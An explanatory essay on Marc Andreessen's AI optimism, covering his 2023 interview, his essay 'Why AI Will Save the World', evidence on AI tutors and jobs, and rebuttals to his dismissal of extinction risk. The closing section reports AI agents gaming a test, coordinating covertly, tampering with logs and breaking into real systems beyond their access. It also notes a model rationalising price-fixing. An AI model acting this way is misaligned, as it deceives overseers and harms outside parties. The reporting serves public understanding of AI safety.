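# Marc Andreessen's Optimism About AI: The 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast Interview and "Why AI Will Save the World"

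## What did Andreessen say about AI in the February 2023 interview?

Marc Andreessen is an American software entrepreneur and venture capitalist. According to Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he co-created the Mosaic web browser while at the University of Illinois, which became the foundation of Netscape, the defining company of the early commercial internet. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

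Marc Andreessen talked to Dwarkesh Patel for 79 minutes on the Dwarkesh Podcast, then called The Lunar Society. The episode, *Marc Andreessen* (2023), came out on 1 February, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and six weeks before it released GPT-4, a much stronger model. Andreessen published his best-known writing on AI, the essay "Why AI Will Save the World", on 6 June. The essay contains his case against "AI doom", none of which appears in the interview.

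Andreessen and Patel discussed AI for a little over two minutes near the start of the interview, and Andreessen came back to it in a few sentences an hour later. They did not discuss alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. They also did not discuss the extinction argument, which holds that AI more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone.

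### The remarks on AI

When Patel asked about the biggest bottleneck on new software, Andreessen answered that the overwhelming fact was AI's effect on coding, and that there was "a real possibility" of every application category being upended within five years. He said applications had traditionally consisted of a database, a front end with forms, and conventions for windows, phones and web pages that people had learned over decades. AI might replace all of this with a written or spoken dialogue, in which a person would tell the machine what to do, get feedback as it worked, and receive the result. He added that the tools for building such applications had barely begun to exist.

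Patel then asked why a16z had no fund dedicated to AI. Andreessen said the question had things backwards. He said the firm sets up separate funds for industries with a different structure, whereas AI was "the next turn on software", and the core fund had always invested in software.

That is still roughly how the firm divides its money. In January 2026 it raised over $15 billion. Horowitz (2026), in *Why Are We Here?*, lists $6.75 billion for growth, $1.7 billion each for apps and infrastructure, $1.176 billion for "American Dynamism", $700 million for biology and health, and $3 billion for other strategies. None of these has AI in its name, though Reuters' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion across five funds for tech startup investments* (2026) calls one of the $1.7 billion funds an AI infrastructure fund. By Andreessen's logic, the label makes little difference, because a software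 infrastructure fund will invest in AI companies anyway.

A less flattering reading of the missing fund is that a16z was busy with crypto, which takes up about thirteen minutes of the 2023 interview. In Latent Space's *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser* (April 2026), the co-host swyx recalled teasing a16z in October 2022 for going deep into crypto and ignoring AI, and asked whether there had been a meeting to change course. Andreessen replied that he had been doing AI since the late 1980s and that the firm had done machine learning from the beginning, but he did not say whether there had been a meeting.

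Andreessen's last remark about AI in the interview came when Patel asked what could cause a16z to fail. He said the firm could survive losing one or two of its six investment areas, but all six depended on software. Several could fail together if AI didn't work, if governments outlawed it, or if it "fundamentally makes economics worse". He was describing a risk to a16z's returns, and he thought it unlikely.

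### Managers, founders and money

Most of the interview is about who builds new things and who pays for them. Andreessen takes his framework from the American political thinker James Burnham, who described two kinds of capitalism in the 1940s. In the older, bourgeois kind, one person owns and runs the business, often under their own name, as Henry Ford did. In managerial capitalism, many scattered shareholders own the company but pay it little attention, and hired managers control it while owning perhaps 1% of the shares. Burnham thought this change was inevitable because big technical organisations need professionals to run them. Andreessen agrees and thinks the change is now complete.

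On this view, managers are good at running things at scale but bad at building new ones. They lack the training and temperament for it, and a manager who wants to keep the job and the annual pay has every reason to avoid risk. New things therefore have to come from companies that founders still control, and venture capital exists to start enough of those. Andreessen said 99% of the economy is managerial and credited the other 1% with keeping innovation alive. As a startup grows, its founder hands it to a "long suffering number two" who can run it at scale. It then stops inventing, and its most ambitious people quit and come to a16z for money to start new companies.

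The history of AI only partly fits this claim. Researchers at Google, one of the largest and most heavily managed companies, invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. But OpenAI, a startup, was first to release a chatbot to the public. Andreessen himself said on Latent Space that between 2017 and 2021 companies like Google had chatbots and let nobody outside use them. This supports a narrower claim than his, that managers are slow to release new things, but doesn't show that they can't invent them.

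In 2023, Andreessen attributed the lack of startups to a shortage of people. He used the economist Ben Bernanke's phrase "global savings glut" to describe a world with far more capital than good projects, and he endorsed an estimate by Andy Rachleff, a founder of the venture firm Benchmark, that venture capital has five times the money and staff it should. When Patel asked whether a16z should increase its roughly $35 billion under management by orders of magnitude, Andreessen said money was not the underlying question. He wanted to know what it would take to get ten, a hundred or a thousand more Elon Musks, and whether one could find them, train them or "grow them in tanks". The "1000 Elon Musks" in the episode's title comes from this passage, which is about human founders, not AI.

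Andreessen named one other limit, citing the venture capitalist Bill Janeway's argument that venture investing is profitable only where governments have already funded about fifty years of basic research. In practice, it had worked in computing and, about half as well, in biotechnology. Andreessen was more hopeful because computing now reaches into other industries. The best reason in the interview for expecting a lot from AI is that, if AI is software, it draws on the largest existing body of funded research.

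The glut of capital looks less certain now. In April 2026 Andreessen said that chips, memory and data-centre space were selling out for the next three or four years, and that every dollar that ends up in a running processor turns into revenue at once. He had previously said the world lacked projects that could absorb money at that rate. Venture fundraising has also shrunk. Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026) reports that US firms raised $66.1 billion in 2025, against nearly $223 billion in 2022, mainly because investors wanted their old money back before committing more. Founders may still be in short supply, but it is harder to say that idle capital is available to them.

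### Nuclear power and the fear of a ban

Just before the remark about AI being outlawed, Andreessen explained why he took bans seriously. "Innovation could just be outlawed", he said, giving nuclear power as his example. He said the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, had not authorised a new reactor design since its creation nearly fifty years earlier, so building new nuclear plants was illegal. He also saw no prospect of fusion ever being legal. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, whereas today's reactors split heavy ones.

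The first claim is false. The NRC approves reactor designs through certification, which is separate from any application to build at a particular site, according to its *Design Certification Applications for New Reactors*. The NRC's *Backgrounder on New Nuclear Plant Designs* lists seven certified designs, from General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor in May 1997 to a small NuScale reactor in July 2022, half a year before Andreessen spoke. Two reactors of one certified design, Westinghouse's AP1000, now run at the Vogtle site in Georgia. The other six designs also passed the NRC's review, but nobody has finished a plant in the United States with any of them. This hurts his argument more than the miscount does, because a ban on new designs cannot be the reason.

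A narrower complaint is still valid, because entrepreneurs with a really different reactor had little precedent for approval in February 2023. All seven designs use water as a coolant, as the older plants do, and in January 2022 the NRC turned down an application from Oklo, a startup.

The NRC approved construction of the salt-cooled Hermes test reactor in December 2023. In September 2026, after a 14-month review, it cleared the Tennessee Valley Authority to build the country's first commercial small modular reactor, a 300-megawatt unit at Clinch River, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). Six weeks later, it issued a permit for four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026), this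 was the year's third permit for an advanced reactor. The gap of nearly 60 years supports Andreessen's argument, since the last such permit is older than the NRC itself. The Clinch River and Texas projects both still need an operating licence before they can load fuel.

The fusion prediction proved wrong almost at once. In April 2023 the commissioners voted unanimously to regulate fusion machines under the rules for radioactive by-products rather than as reactors. Fusion developers had lobbied for this, according to Power Magazine. The Clean Air Task Force (CATF) does not expect the final federal rule before 2027, but states have already begun issuing licences. Washington State granted Helion two for its Orion plant, and World Nuclear News' *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone* (2026) reports that Helion says no other company in the world has the approvals to build and operate a fusion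 power plant. Tennessee licensed a second company, Type One Energy, that September, according to World Nuclear News' *Tennessee issues licence for fusion plant* (2026).

So the precedent Andreessen relied on when he worried about AI is weaker than he made it sound. Regulators can slow a technology down for decades, but they can also change their minds, and in this case they did so within a few years. Andreessen has kept the general view. In June 2026, *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) still presented regulation and institutions, more than technology, as the main barriers to progress.

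### The five-year forecast

The deadline for his forecast about applications is February 2028. The forecast is hard to judge because he said "might" nearly every time and never said what would count as upending a category. It also combines two predictions, one about how people make software and one about what the software is like to use.

The first prediction has largely come true, and early. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) places an "inflection point" for coding agents in November 2025 and says the bottleneck has since moved to testing. People with no technical training now build software too. Replit, which sells them tools for it, has reached $250 million in annual revenue, according to a16z's *Replit's CEO on Vibe Coding, Wealth Building* (2026). Because a16z is an investor in Replit, it is a friendly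 source, but the trend is not in doubt.

The second prediction is further from coming true. The dialogue he described exists most fully in personal agents such as OpenClaw, which carry out plain-language instructions on the user's computer. But when he discussed these agents on Latent Space, his evidence was about enthusiasts. He had friends who spent $1,000 a day running theirs, and he guessed that perhaps 5,000 people had given an agent access to a bank account. His prediction was about "every application category", which includes payroll and hospital records as well as programming, and the strong evidence so far is about programming.

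Andreessen has since gone further than his 2023 forecast. He told Latent Space that good software, always scarce, was becoming "infinitely available", and that in ten years the idea of a programming language might no longer mean much. In 2023 he had pictured a person talking to an application, but now he doubted that people would need interfaces at all, because the users of software would be other bots. Four successive advances changed his estimate: language models, models that reason, agents, and AI that improves itself. He conceded that until the spring of 2025, a well-informed sceptic could still have dismissed AI as pattern completion.

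Andreessen was especially impressed by how simple an agent turned out to be. It is a language model with access to a shell (the text prompt through which programmers command a computer), plus some files and a timer that activates it. Its memory is in the files, so the owner can replace the model and keep the agent. The agent can also rewrite those files to give itself new abilities when asked. Andreessen called the people who let such agents run their lives unsupervised "martyrs to the progress of human civilization", and added that he was not doing it himself. When swyx brought up alignment as a worry about agents dealing with one another, Andreessen moved on to discussing a website where agents hire humans.

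In the 2026 conversation, Andreessen also connected AI to Burnham, which he never did in the 2023 one. He said bots are very good at paperwork and reports, so a founder could hand the managerial work to AI and stay in charge of a large company. That would be a "third model", combining the founder's inventiveness with the manager's reach. It would also break the cycle he had described to Patel, in which every successful startup ends up run by managers.

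He was much more cautious about the wider economy. He said California requires 900 hours of training to become a hairdresser, and estimated that about 35% of the economy requires some similar certification. About 25,000 working dockers had won a promise of no further automation by going on strike. He expected this kind of resistance in law, housing, government, schools and health care, and said society would be lucky if it adopted AI quickly.

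## What future does the essay describe, and is it arriving?

Andreessen (2023) argues in *Why AI Will Save the World* that human intelligence improves almost every outcome in life, from income and health to parenting. He says AI will "profoundly augment" that intelligence and can therefore improve nearly everything people care about. The essay is nearly 7,000 words long, according to the page for *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), but this argument takes up only the opening pages. Most of the rest deals with dangers that other people see.

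Andreessen supports the premise about intelligence with decades of social science on the better outcomes of smarter people, and with history, in which applied intelligence took humanity from subsistence farming to modern living standards. He puts that rise at about 10,000-fold over 4,000 years. This can't be right as a measure of income, because a ten-thousandth of what the average American produces today is less than $10 a year, and nobody could have lived on that. But the rise was huge on any estimate, and his argument doesn't depend on that figure.

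The step from there to AI is weaker, because the studies compare people who differ in their own intelligence and don't measure what happens when someone gets help from a machine. That help might work as well as a better mind, or it might leave the person with less practice at thinking. Some of the outcomes on his list are also relative. Occupational status, for example, can't rise for everyone if everyone gets the same boost. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, objected that people have also used their intelligence to build weapons, and that Andreessen lists only the successes.

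Andreessen predicts that every child will grow up with an AI tutor with unlimited patience, compassion and knowledge, and that every adult will have an assistant that is also a coach and therapist. Scientists, artists, doctors and engineers will have AI collaborators. Leaders will too, and he thinks this may matter most because their decisions affect so many people. He also expects productivity growth to accelerate "dramatically", bringing new industries and higher wages, and he expects fewer people to die in wars. He gives no dates and hardly any quantities, so one can only check whether things are moving in the direction he described.

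### What is new since the interview

Four months earlier, Andreessen had told Patel that "technology is a better way of doing things" and that its share of the economy would only go up. He said it would next change large, slow industries such as education, health care, law and government. He called universities a cartel because their own administrators staff the bodies that decide which institutions can receive federal student loans. In health care, he said, massive spending had barely changed how long people live. The essay takes the same view of education and health care.

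But he didn't mention AI when he talked to Patel about schools. He expected an "educational revolution" but didn't know whether it would happen online or in person, or whether startups or fed-up employers would drive it. The AI tutor first appears in the essay. His firm has since backed another route. *Inside Silicon Valley's bet on a new path to landing a job* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Horowitz Andreessen Academy offers some students AI skills and "proof of work" as an alternative to college.

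Besides replying to critics of AI, the essay makes an argument about jobs and claims that developing and spreading AI is a "moral obligation". The moral claim depends on the essay's forecasts. If AI will bring cures and wealth, then delaying it will lead to deaths. The claim is therefore only as strong as the forecasts, and it doesn't justify spreading AI where the benefits don't follow.

Andreessen told Patel that most university research was "fake" because other researchers could not replicate it. That is in tension with the essay, where his case for AI starts from a finding about intelligence that he calls the most validated conclusion of social science. Research on intelligence has held up better than much of psychology, so the exception may be justified, but he doesn't argue for it.

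### A tutor for every child

The AI tutor is the easiest forecast to test, and Prakash (2023) singled it out in Fortune the day after the essay appeared. The usual reason for high hopes is a result the psychologist Benjamin Bloom published in 1984 in *The 2 Sigma Problem*. His doctoral students compared pupils in ordinary classes of about 30 with pupils who had a tutor. The average tutored pupil did better than about 98% of the ordinary class, scoring two "sigma" above its average. Sigma is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread.

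In the interview, Patel mentioned Bloom only in passing. When Andreessen complained that Stanford had more administrators than students, Patel replied that in a happier world each student could get an administrator as a personal tutor.

Two sigma is too high a bar for AI, because human tutors rarely reach it. Bloom's tutored pupils also had to master each unit before starting the next, with tests and corrections along the way, so tutoring alone did not produce the whole gain. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020) reviewed 96 randomised studies of human tutoring and found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations.

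The best result for an AI tutor in 2026 comes from Sierra Leone. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which teachers led pupils in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Google describes this as more than a year of typical progress, a comparison that also reflects how slowly pupils there normally advance. Google was testing its own product, but the effect is plausible, since it is about two-thirds of what human tutors achieve. Stronger students gained the most, so the tutor may widen gaps within a class even as it raises the average.

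Two American trials had worse results. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 Tennessee middle schools that used Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with an AI tutor built in. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, worked with 30 instructors at a university and compared sections of the same course. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

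The trials differ in age group, country and software, so nobody can be certain why the results diverge. One plausible reason is that in Sierra Leone a teacher made sure the pupils used the tutor. Andreessen attributed all of the patience and knowledge to the machine, but a patient tutor doesn't help a pupil who never opens it, and one that is too helpful may do the student's work. He is right that the technology can reach almost every child with an internet connection. His claim that it will help them "maximize their potential" has so far proved true only in some classrooms.

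### Science and war

His forecast for science is holding up much better. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (2026) describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Medicine is slower because patients have to be treated and followed. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a Phase 3 trial of a lung drug found with AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

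Andreessen predicted that AI advisers would help military commanders make better decisions and avoid "unnecessary bloodshed". In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

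### Jobs, wages and prices

Andreessen's argument about jobs starts from the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that any work a machine does is lost to people. He says machines let companies produce more with less, which lowers prices and leaves customers with money for other things, which somebody has to make. He argues that wages rise too, because machines make workers more productive and competition makes employers pay workers according to their marginal productivity, meaning what an extra hour of their work adds.

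Suppose a worker makes 10 units an hour that sell for $3 each, so she brings in $30 an hour. With AI she makes 30 units an hour, and the price falls to $1.50. She now brings in $45 an hour, and customers pay half as much. The company can afford to pay her more, but each unit takes only a third as much of her time. To keep everyone employed, the company has to sell three times as many units, and halving the price may not increase demand that much.

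Suppose sales only double. Three workers used to make 30 units an hour, which sold for $90 in total. Now two workers make 60 units an hour, which sell for the same $90, and the third loses her job. Andreessen argues that new work can follow. The two remaining workers each bring in an extra $15 an hour, and together that $30 equals what the third used to bring in. If they receive that money and spend it on something new, she can earn her living by making it.

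This is a good argument, and the history of employment mostly supports it. Andreessen recalls the panics over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, and notes that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. But the argument leaves open how long the third worker will wait for a new job and, as Jacobs pointed out in his notes, whether that job will be as good as her old one. It also depends on the extra money reaching workers promptly, which hasn't always happened. Allen (2009), in *Engels' Pause*, estimated that output per worker in Britain rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%.

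The larger problem is that the AI in this example still needs the worker. Suppose instead that a machine alone can make 30 units for $5. The theory that wages follow marginal productivity would still hold, but it would now mean that no employer will pay a person more than $5 for the same 30 units, however hard she works.

Andreessen considers the case where machines replace all existing human labour. He writes that prices would drop to "virtually zero", demand would explode, and entrepreneurs would hire as many people and as much AI as they could to meet it. If AI took over that work too, the cycle would repeat.

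He is partly right about prices. Once competition pushes the price of a machine-made unit down to the machine's cost, about 17 cents, her $5 wage buys 30 units, three times as many as her old $30 wage did. But machines can't make more land, and there is no reason for her rent to fall to a sixth, as her wage did. Andreessen himself describes housing as one of the sectors most resistant to technology.

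He also doesn't explain why the entrepreneurs would hire people if AI could do the new jobs more cheaply. Economists have a better answer than his: comparative advantage. If machine time is scarce and a chip can earn more doing something else, then using it to make these units really costs more than $5, and people keep the work that there isn't enough machine time to do. His remark in April 2026 that chips were selling out years in advance suggests that machine time is scarce for now. But comparative advantage implies only that people would have some work, not that they could live on the wage, which would fall as chips became more plentiful.

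### Who gets the gains?

If wages fell while output soared, the money would go to whoever owned the machines. Andreessen treats this worry as a revival of Marxism. He replies that owners get richest by selling to everyone, and that competition pushes them to cut prices until the whole world can afford the product, so customers "capture most of the generated value". His evidence in 2023 was that anyone could use Microsoft's and Google's chatbots for free. For the general claim, he links to a summary of research by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created.

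All of this is evidence that people will be able to use AI, but not that they will have an income. Andreessen's own example is Tesla, which started with an expensive sports car and used the profits to develop cheaper cars. This gave more people electric cars and made Elon Musk "the richest man in the world". Fortunes like Musk's have so far been compatible with rising living standards because most people earn wages, which go further when products get cheaper. If machines did all the work, people would need another source of income, such as shares or payments from the state, and he doesn't say what it would be.

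Andreessen thinks the real cause of inequality is the lack of technology in housing, education and health care, where he says governments do the most to keep it out. That may well explain why those things cost so much, but it doesn't settle who would own the AI if governments allowed it in.

### What has happened to jobs so far

Andreessen claimed on Joe Rogan's podcast on 19 May 2026 that artificial general intelligence, or AI at roughly human level, had already arrived, as Hale (2026) reports in *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago’*. He still expects it to help workers more than replace them. The summary a16z published with the episode, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), describes AI as a "universal layer of cognitive augmentation". Andreessen expressed the same view a month later in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future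 of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026).

His examples on Rogan's podcast were less consistent. The progressive news site Common Dreams, which is hostile to him, quotes them at length. He described programmers who produce five to twenty times as much code with AI and work longer hours than ever, because their agents sit idle while they sleep. He called them "AI vampires", exhausted and "absolutely ecstatic". They resemble the worker who makes 30 units with AI's help. But he also described a graphic designer who spends two weeks on a screen display and gets angry when the client goes back to the old version. He said a bot will cheerfully try a dozen more times, never gets drunk or sick, and "never files HR complaints". In this example the AI works alone, and the designer has to compete with its price. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, responded that the government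 should tax AI agents more than workers.

In April, Andreessen called stories of AI job losses "all fake" and predicted a "massive jobs boom". In a May essay, his partner David George called the idea of an AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy" (Fortune, 2026). Yet in the week of the Rogan interview, Meta cut 8,000 jobs and Intuit cut about 17% of its staff while both companies were shifting their focus to AI.

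Andreessen says companies hired too many people and are using AI as an excuse to get rid of them. *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he put the overstaffing at 75%. Patel had already cited his view that big technology companies had two to four times the staff they needed in the 2023 interview, so he didn't invent it to explain away the layoffs. Layoff announcements are still poor evidence for either side, because a company would rather credit AI than admit to bad hiring.

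Payroll data are better evidence, though they don't settle the matter either. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers since generative AI came into wide use. The comparison allowed for company-wide shocks, so general overstaffing is a less likely cause. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and the losses were concentrated where AI tends to do the task rather than assist with it. This is roughly what one would expect if some young workers were already competing with AI that works without a person.

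*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that AI had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. It linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. This is evidence against both mass job loss and the wage boom Andreessen predicts. Users saved about 3% of their time, and little of this showed up in their pay. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do much work on their own.

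The more recent US evidence falls between these two. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. It did find tentative signs that employers in those occupations had slowed their hiring of young people, which layoff announcements would not show.

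## Why does he reject the argument that AI could kill us all, and do his reasons hold?

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems stronger than GPT-4. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time that a pause was too little and that governments should be willing to bomb data centres that broke a ban. On 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

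In his essay, published a week later, Andreessen rejects the extinction argument on three grounds: AI can't have goals because it isn't alive, nobody can test the argument, and the people who believe it are in a cult or are paid for their views. He defended the first two at more length a few weeks later in his Stratechery interview with Ben Thompson, and he debated the subject with the writer Sam Harris that summer. Patel replied to the essay in a post called "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI".

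### AI is not alive

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", meaning that it applies to machines a notion that only makes sense for living things. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Only living things, which evolution has shaped to fight for survival, have goals.
2. AI is not alive. It is mathematics and code.
3. So AI has no goals.
4. Something without goals can't decide to kill anyone.
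5. So AI will not decide to kill us.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI isn't alive, but Andreessen's claim that it has no goals is more doubtful. A chess program doesn't want to win and feels nothing when it loses. It still compares possible moves, picks the ones most likely to lead to checkmate, and changes its plan when the opponent blocks it. The best way to predict its next move is to assume that it is trying to win.

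A "goal" can mean a desire or an outcome that a system's choices steer towards. If it means a desire, AI may well have no goals, but that doesn't make it safe, because a program without desires can still beat you. If it means an outcome, step 1 is false, because chess programs have had goals for decades without being alive. The extinction argument only needs goals of this second kind.

Chess also helps explain why an AI with a harmless goal might do harmful things. A program whose only aim is to win, and which learned the game by playing itself, will still protect its queen, because a queen is useful in almost any plan for winning. Money, computing power and staying switched on are similarly useful for almost any goal outside chess. An AI told to cure a disease and an AI told to win a trading contest are both more likely to succeed if they have more computers and nobody turns them off. Philosophers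 call this instrumental convergence. It means an AI could come into conflict with people without hating them or fearing death.

This doesn't show that AI will kill anyone. A chess program never tries to stop its owner from unplugging it, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To take over, an AI would have to understand the world, be able to act in it, and be more capable than everyone trying to stop it. Andreessen may be right about whether such a system will exist and what its goals would be, but these are factual questions that the category error argument doesn't settle.

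He has a better argument about where aggression comes from. Thompson asked him whether chimpanzees might once have told each other not to worry about humans. Andreessen answered that evolution works through conflict, so living things are "wired for combat", whereas a machine "has what we design into it", as Stratechery records. This is a good reason not to expect an AI to have an inborn urge to dominate, but it is misleading about how developers make today's language models. Developers choose examples and a way of scoring the results, rather than writing the model's behaviour themselves, and an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the scores improve. They get whatever behaviour earns a high score, which may not be what they intended.

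Andreessen also told Thompson that people are "completely capable of understanding" AI, because textbooks explain the mathematics. Textbooks explain the arithmetic, but not why a particular trained model behaves as it does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, publicly objected to the "just math" argument in November 2024, even though he saw no immediate danger from the models of the time (Hays, 2024, *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*). One could equally say, correctly, that a brain is just cells passing signals to one another, but that wouldn't let you predict what its owner will do.

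Alan Jacobs noticed that the essay is inconsistent about what AI is. It describes the AI tutor as "infinitely compassionate" and offering "the machine version of infinite love", but when it discusses extinction, it says AI is only code and doesn't want anything. Jacobs calls this a bait and switch. Andreessen could reply that he was describing how the tutor behaves, not what it feels. That is a reasonable reply, but it also supports the argument that AI could be dangerous, because if a machine can act compassionately without feeling compassion, it can pursue a goal without wanting anything.

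### The paperclip problem

The best-known illustration of the extinction argument is an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything into paperclips, including people. Andreessen finds this incoherent. He told Thompson that an AI clever enough to get around every safeguard wouldn't be so stupid as to think only paperclips mattered.

The usual answer is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. It holds that a system's ability to reach its goals can vary independently of what those goals are. Human behavior gives some support to this. People know that sex evolved for reproduction, and they use contraception anyway. Understanding the process that made them hasn't led them to adopt its "aim".

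Thompson asked whether Andreessen was relying on the same separation himself, since he imagines an AI with superhuman intelligence and no drive. Andreessen compared the thesis to the Marxist idea of false consciousness, which doesn't answer the question. His two positions are hard to combine, because he has a reason to rule out the paperclip maker only if great intelligence brings sensible goals with it, and in that case AI can have goals after all.

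Andreessen's point that anyone can have a moral argument with a chatbot, and that chatbots are good at it, has held up fairly well. Language models learn a great deal about what people value from human writing, which makes a single-minded paperclip maker look less likely than it did when Bostrom was writing. But a model that can reason about ethics doesn't always act on its conclusions. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 found justifications for price-fixing in a business test, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical.

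### Do builders control what they build?

Patel agrees with much of the essay. He thinks regulation often backfires and that people overstate the danger of misinformation. But he complains that Andreessen substitutes "aphorisms for arguments" when discussing the danger of losing control of AI.

Andreessen's main aphorism is that people build AI, own it and therefore control it. Patel, in a line quoted by Leonhard (2023) in *Marc Andreessen’s “Why AI Will Save the World”*, calls the idea that you will completely control any system you build "obviously false", and adds that a hacker like Andreessen should know it. Patel's examples include the engineers at Chernobyl, who didn't want a meltdown, and the biologists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, who didn't want a pandemic. The Wuhan example is weak because nobody has established that the pandemic started in the laboratory, but there are plenty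 of others. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which yielded 15 megatons when the bomb's designers expected 6. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*, recalls a worm that a graduate student released in 1988, which infected about 6,000 computers within a day, a tenth of the internet at the time.

These systems didn't need minds to get out of control, but they also didn't work against the people trying to contain them, and all of them were eventually contained. Patel expects AI to be worse because he thinks it is "potentially more powerful than any human".

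Some of his readers objected to that. One pointed out that Andreessen writes about augmenting human intelligence, not surpassing it. Another said Patel had missed the point about the category error. This reader argued that AI is a set of statistical models, that imagining a program with a mind of its own doesn't make one possible, and that regulating AI is like regulating lasers in case somebody builds one that burns through the Earth's core. That position was respectable in 2023 but is much harder to hold now. Andreessen can't use it, because he said in May 2026 that AI at roughly human level had already arrived.

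Andreessen's answer to the problem of control is trial and error. Engineers build something, test it, find out what goes wrong and work out how to contain it, and he told Thompson that our species has an excellent record at this. He is right about the record, but trial and error works only if tests show how the system will behave in real use and people can still fix the problem after the first serious failure. His disagreement with the people he calls doomers is largely about whether very capable AI will meet these conditions.

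### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of agents did this to find out how the test was graded, according to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026) summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had kept in separate environments, communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. At least one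 agent called another's actions malicious and did not take part.

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents of its own, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The test instructions told its Claude models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access, and they got into real companies' systems. Anthropic first treated this as an operational failure, because the models had kept saying everything was a simulation, but it had changed its mind by September. When its researchers replayed the worst case with stronger hints that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission.

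Anthropic calls this behaviour reckless and misaligned, but it found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no attempt to hide anything and no coordination with other agents. These findings don't cover a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported. The OpenAI agents coordinated and tried to interfere with records, but they too seem to have been trying to get a test result. Nothing in either set of incidents shows a wish to harm people.

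That gives Andreessen some support, but less than it might seem, because the extinction argument doesn't assume that AI wants to harm people. The argument is that a capable system may do damage while pursuing an ordinary task, and this happened on a small scale. These incidents are still very far from human extinction. People regained control in every case, and the Claude models had instructions to attack something, which is not how most people use AI.

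Higgins (2026) is more sceptical, saying in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI hadn't restricted its agents properly and that commentators uncritically accepted an industry story about how powerful they were. Poor restriction certainly contributed, and Anthropic thinks its own incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But this means that AI is "controlled by people" only as long as nobody makes a mistake with the settings.

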